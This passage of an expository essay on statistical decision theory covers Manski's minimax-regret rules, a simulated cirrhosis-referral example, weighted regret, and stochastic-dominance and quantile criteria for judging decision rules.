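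Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, considers a clinician who can either watch a patient or treat her aggressively. Watching is worth 1 if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill, and aggressive treatment is worth ½ either way. If the clinician has no records, the maximum regret is ½ for always making the same choice and ¼ for choosing by coin toss.

Suppose she has one past record and acts as if every patient were like that one. If a share p of patients are ill, and p is below ½, watching is better. She treats aggressively with probability p, and her regret when she does is ½ − p, so her expected regret is p(½ − p). This is highest at p = ¼, where it equals 1/16. The calculation for p above ½ is symmetrical, so a single record cuts the maximum regret from ¼ to 1/16.

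Larger problems need simulation. Dominitz and Manski give the example of an internist who must decide whether to refer women with cirrhosis to a liver specialist. If a woman's liver can still repair itself, the internist only needs to monitor her. If it cannot, her cirrhosis is severe and she needs a specialist and perhaps a transplant. Monitoring is worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and referral is worth 0.6 in both. Referral is therefore better if more than 40 per cent of women of this type have severe cirrhosis.

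The internist doesn't know that percentage. She assumes that it is between 20 and 60, and that the percentage among otherwise similar men is within 10 points of it. The program estimates the women's percentage with a weighted average of the records, which can give a woman's record more weight than a man's. It recommends referral if the estimate is above 40 per cent. To find the maximum regret, Manski used a 50 by 50 grid of values for the two percentages and simulated 20,000 samples at each point.

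| Records | Women's records only | All records count equally | Best weighted average | Weight of a woman's record relative to a man's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 women, 10 men | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 3 |
| 5 women, 15 men | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.034 | 6 |
| 30 women, 10 men | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 4 |

The first figure is easy to check. With ten women's records, the worst state is one in which about 53 per cent of women have severe cirrhosis. The program then wrongly recommends against referral if at most four of the ten women have it, which happens 31 per cent of the time. The loss from that mistake is 0.53 − 0.40 = 0.13, so the expected loss is 0.31 × 0.13 = 0.040. For five women, an exact calculation gives 0.064, while the simulation gave 0.065. The largest of many simulated averages tends to be slightly too high because chance has usually pushed it up.

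Dominitz and Manski warn that a weight chosen by cross-validation could have nearly twice the lowest maximum regret (0.065 compared with 0.034 in the second row of the table). The table shows that the weight matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that cross-validation chooses it badly, because those figures are for two fixed weights and cross-validation would choose different weights for different samples. Choosing a weight by cross-validation is itself a rule from data to action, so a designer could evaluate it with the same simulation.

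### What the guarantee leaves out

With two unknown rates and 50 possible values for each, the grid has 2,500 states. If the program used ten yes-or-no facts about each patient, there would be 1,024 types of patient and 50 to the power of 1,024 states. Dominitz and Manski accept that such problems are hard to compute and ask machine-learning researchers to help. No general method exists for finding the best of all possible rules either, so a designer usually searches a small family of them. The 0.030 in the table is the best result for a weighted average, and another kind of rule may do better.

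The guarantee also holds only for the states on the list. Suppose 60 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men have severe cirrhosis, a gap of 30 points instead of the 10 that the internist allowed. With 5 women and 15 men, the expected regret of counting all the records equally is then 0.14, compared with the 0.051 in the table. The maximum regret of using only the women's records doesn't depend on the men's rate.

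Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that a list that is too short makes some actions look dominated when they are not, while one that is too long makes some look worth considering when they are not. They recommend a "realistic" list, but admit that this term is also vague.

Their November 2026 paper proposes a softer boundary. The planner gives each state a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1 and multiplies the regret in that state by this number before taking the maximum. Suppose the internist has no records and thinks the share of severe cases lies between 10 and 60 per cent. The maximum regret is 0.2 for never referring and 0.3 for always referring, so she refers nobody. If she extends the range to 80 per cent, the maximum regret of never referring rises to 0.4 and she refers everyone. If she keeps the wider range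 but gives shares above 60 per cent a membership of one half, the maximum regret of never referring falls back to 0.2 and she again refers nobody.

Degrees of membership are not probabilities and don't have to add up to one. Under weighted minimax regret, the sample does not change them, in keeping with ex ante evaluation. The internist's decision now depends on a number that she must choose without a formula. A small change in that number need not reverse her decision, whereas adding a state can. Dominitz and Manski plan to find out whether real decision-makers can supply such numbers.

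### Once the program has been trained

The hospital that uses the program is in a different position from the team that designed it. Suppose the hospital has recorded severe cirrhosis in 2 of 5 women and 9 of 15 men. With the best weight from the table, the estimate for women is 46 per cent. Referral is worthwhile only above 40 per cent, so the program recommends referring all women of this type. Specialists then find severe cirrhosis in only 60 of the first 200 women referred, or 30 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 24 to 36 per cent, which is below the threshold for referral.

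The hospital should stop referring these women automatically, because these 200 cases contradict the program's recommendation. The program's low maximum regret was a good reason to choose it before anyone knew what the records would contain, but it doesn't justify ignoring these cases. The designers could have planned for this by making the program count new cases and change its recommendation when enough of them contradict it. Their rule would then cover later data, as Wald's sequential test does.

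Manski argues that a test on new data shows only how the algorithm performed on those data. This is wrong if the 200 women are a random sample of those the hospital will treat, because researchers can then use sampling theory to generalize to the rest. He accepts in a footnote that sampling theory can apply when researchers understand how the data arose. His objection to accuracy as a measure is better founded. If 45 per cent of the women had severe cirrhosis, predicting a mild case for every woman would be right more often than wrong, but the hospital should still refer them all.

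Designers can also make some choices after seeing part of the data. Manski treats the numbers of women and men in the records as fixed. He notes that if these numbers depend on chance, his results still hold for a designer who judges performance given the numbers that occurred. The program can therefore count the women and men first and choose a weight for those numbers before it uses any outcomes. The health service did much the same when it waited to learn the sizes of its treatment groups.

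### Looking beyond the average

If a thousand hospitals train the program on their own records, their average loss will probably be close to its expected value, as in Neyman's long run of different problems. A hospital that trains the program only once has no such assurance, even if it treats a million patients, because a mistake caused by an unlucky set of records affects all of them and does not average out.

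Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, see no compelling reason to judge a rule only by its mean loss. They compare the whole distribution of losses over possible samples. In a given state, one rule is better than another by *stochastic dominance* if its chance of a loss above any given amount is never higher than the other's, and is lower for at least one amount. They would discard a rule if another does at least as well by this standard in every state and better in at least one.

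Suppose that in a certain state method A always loses 2 units. Method B loses nothing with 90 per cent of training samples and 15 units with the rest, and method C loses nothing with 90 per cent and 12 units with the rest. C stochastically dominates B. C has a lower mean loss than A, 1.2 compared with 2, but does not stochastically dominate it, because C has a 10 per cent chance of losing more than 2 units and A has none. If the same were true in every state, Wald would discard A, while Manski and Tetenov would keep it for a hospital that could not withstand a loss of 12 units.

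This standard does not change which rules to discard when a planner must choose one of two actions for everybody, as the internist does. Each state then has only two possible losses, so the chance of error determines both the mean loss and the whole distribution of losses.

Suppose someone measures how far the rates at three hospitals are from the national average, and each measurement has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The *James–Stein estimator* multiplies all three measurements by 1 − 1/S, where S is the sum of their squares. Its expected total squared error is lower than that of the unadjusted measurements, whatever the true differences are, so using the measurements unadjusted is inadmissible in Wald's sense. If all three true differences are zero, the expected error is 2 instead of 3.

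Manski and Tetenov simulated that case 100 million times and found that the James–Stein estimator is more likely than the plain measurements to have a total squared error above about 12. When S is very small, 1 − 1/S is a large negative number, and multiplying by it moves the estimates far past zero. The probability of an error above 20 is about 0.26 per cent for the James–Stein estimator and 0.02 per cent for the plain measurements. The James–Stein estimator therefore does not stochastically dominate the plain measurements. A modified version replaces any negative multiplier with zero. In simulations, Manski and Tetenov found no true values for which this version failed to dominate the plain measurements, but they have not proved that there are none.

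### Judging a rule by a quantile

Manski and Tetenov suggest that a planner who considers more than the mean could choose among the remaining rules by a *quantile* of loss, such as the loss that a rule does not exceed in 90 per cent of samples. An error then counts in full if it happens more than 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise not at all. For the health service, picking the worse treatment 5 per cent of the time when the recovery rates differed by 10 points had a slightly higher expected regret than picking it 40 per cent of the time when they differed by one point. The 90 per cent quantiles of regret are 0 and 0.01 respectively, so the second case is now worse.

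The possible states determine whether any rule can achieve zero maximum regret by this measure. The factory's sequential test achieves it because both its error rates are below 10 per cent. Manski and Tetenov prove under mild conditions that no rule can do so if the difference between two treatments can be arbitrarily small, because any rule errs almost half the time when the difference is small enough. For a planner who looks only at the best 40 per cent of samples, zero regret is too easy to achieve, since even a coin toss has none.

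Using a quantile of the loss can also make the minimax criterion less extreme. The water authority's minimax rule was to close the well whatever the test showed. Suppose the authority instead judges each rule by the 75th percentile of its loss across samples. Closing only after a positive test errs 10 per cent of the time if the well is safe and 20 per cent if it is unsafe, so its loss by this measure is 0 if the well is safe and 5 if it is unsafe. Always closing has a loss of 5 in both states. The two rules have the same maximum loss, but the one that uses the test does better when the well is safe.

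A planner with a single prior who minimises expected loss reaches the same decision whether she plans before seeing the data or waits for it, but one who minimises a quantile of loss may not. Manski and Tetenov note that minimising a quantile over all states and samples generally differs from minimising it after each data set. Suppose the authority thinks the well has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. If it always leaves the well open, it has an 80 per cent chance of losing nothing, so the 75 per cent quantile of its loss is 0. If it closes the well only after a positive test, the chance of losing nothing falls to 72 per cent, and the quantile is 5. The best plan before testing is therefore to leave the well open whatever the result.

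After a positive test, however, the well is unsafe with probability two thirds. The quantile is then 20 for leaving it open and 5 for closing it, so the authority wants to close it. This conflicts with its plan because quantiles, unlike averages, do not split into a separate term for each test result. The authority has a single prior and updates it correctly, yet it would need a commitment to carry out its plan, which is to leave open a well that is probably unsafe.
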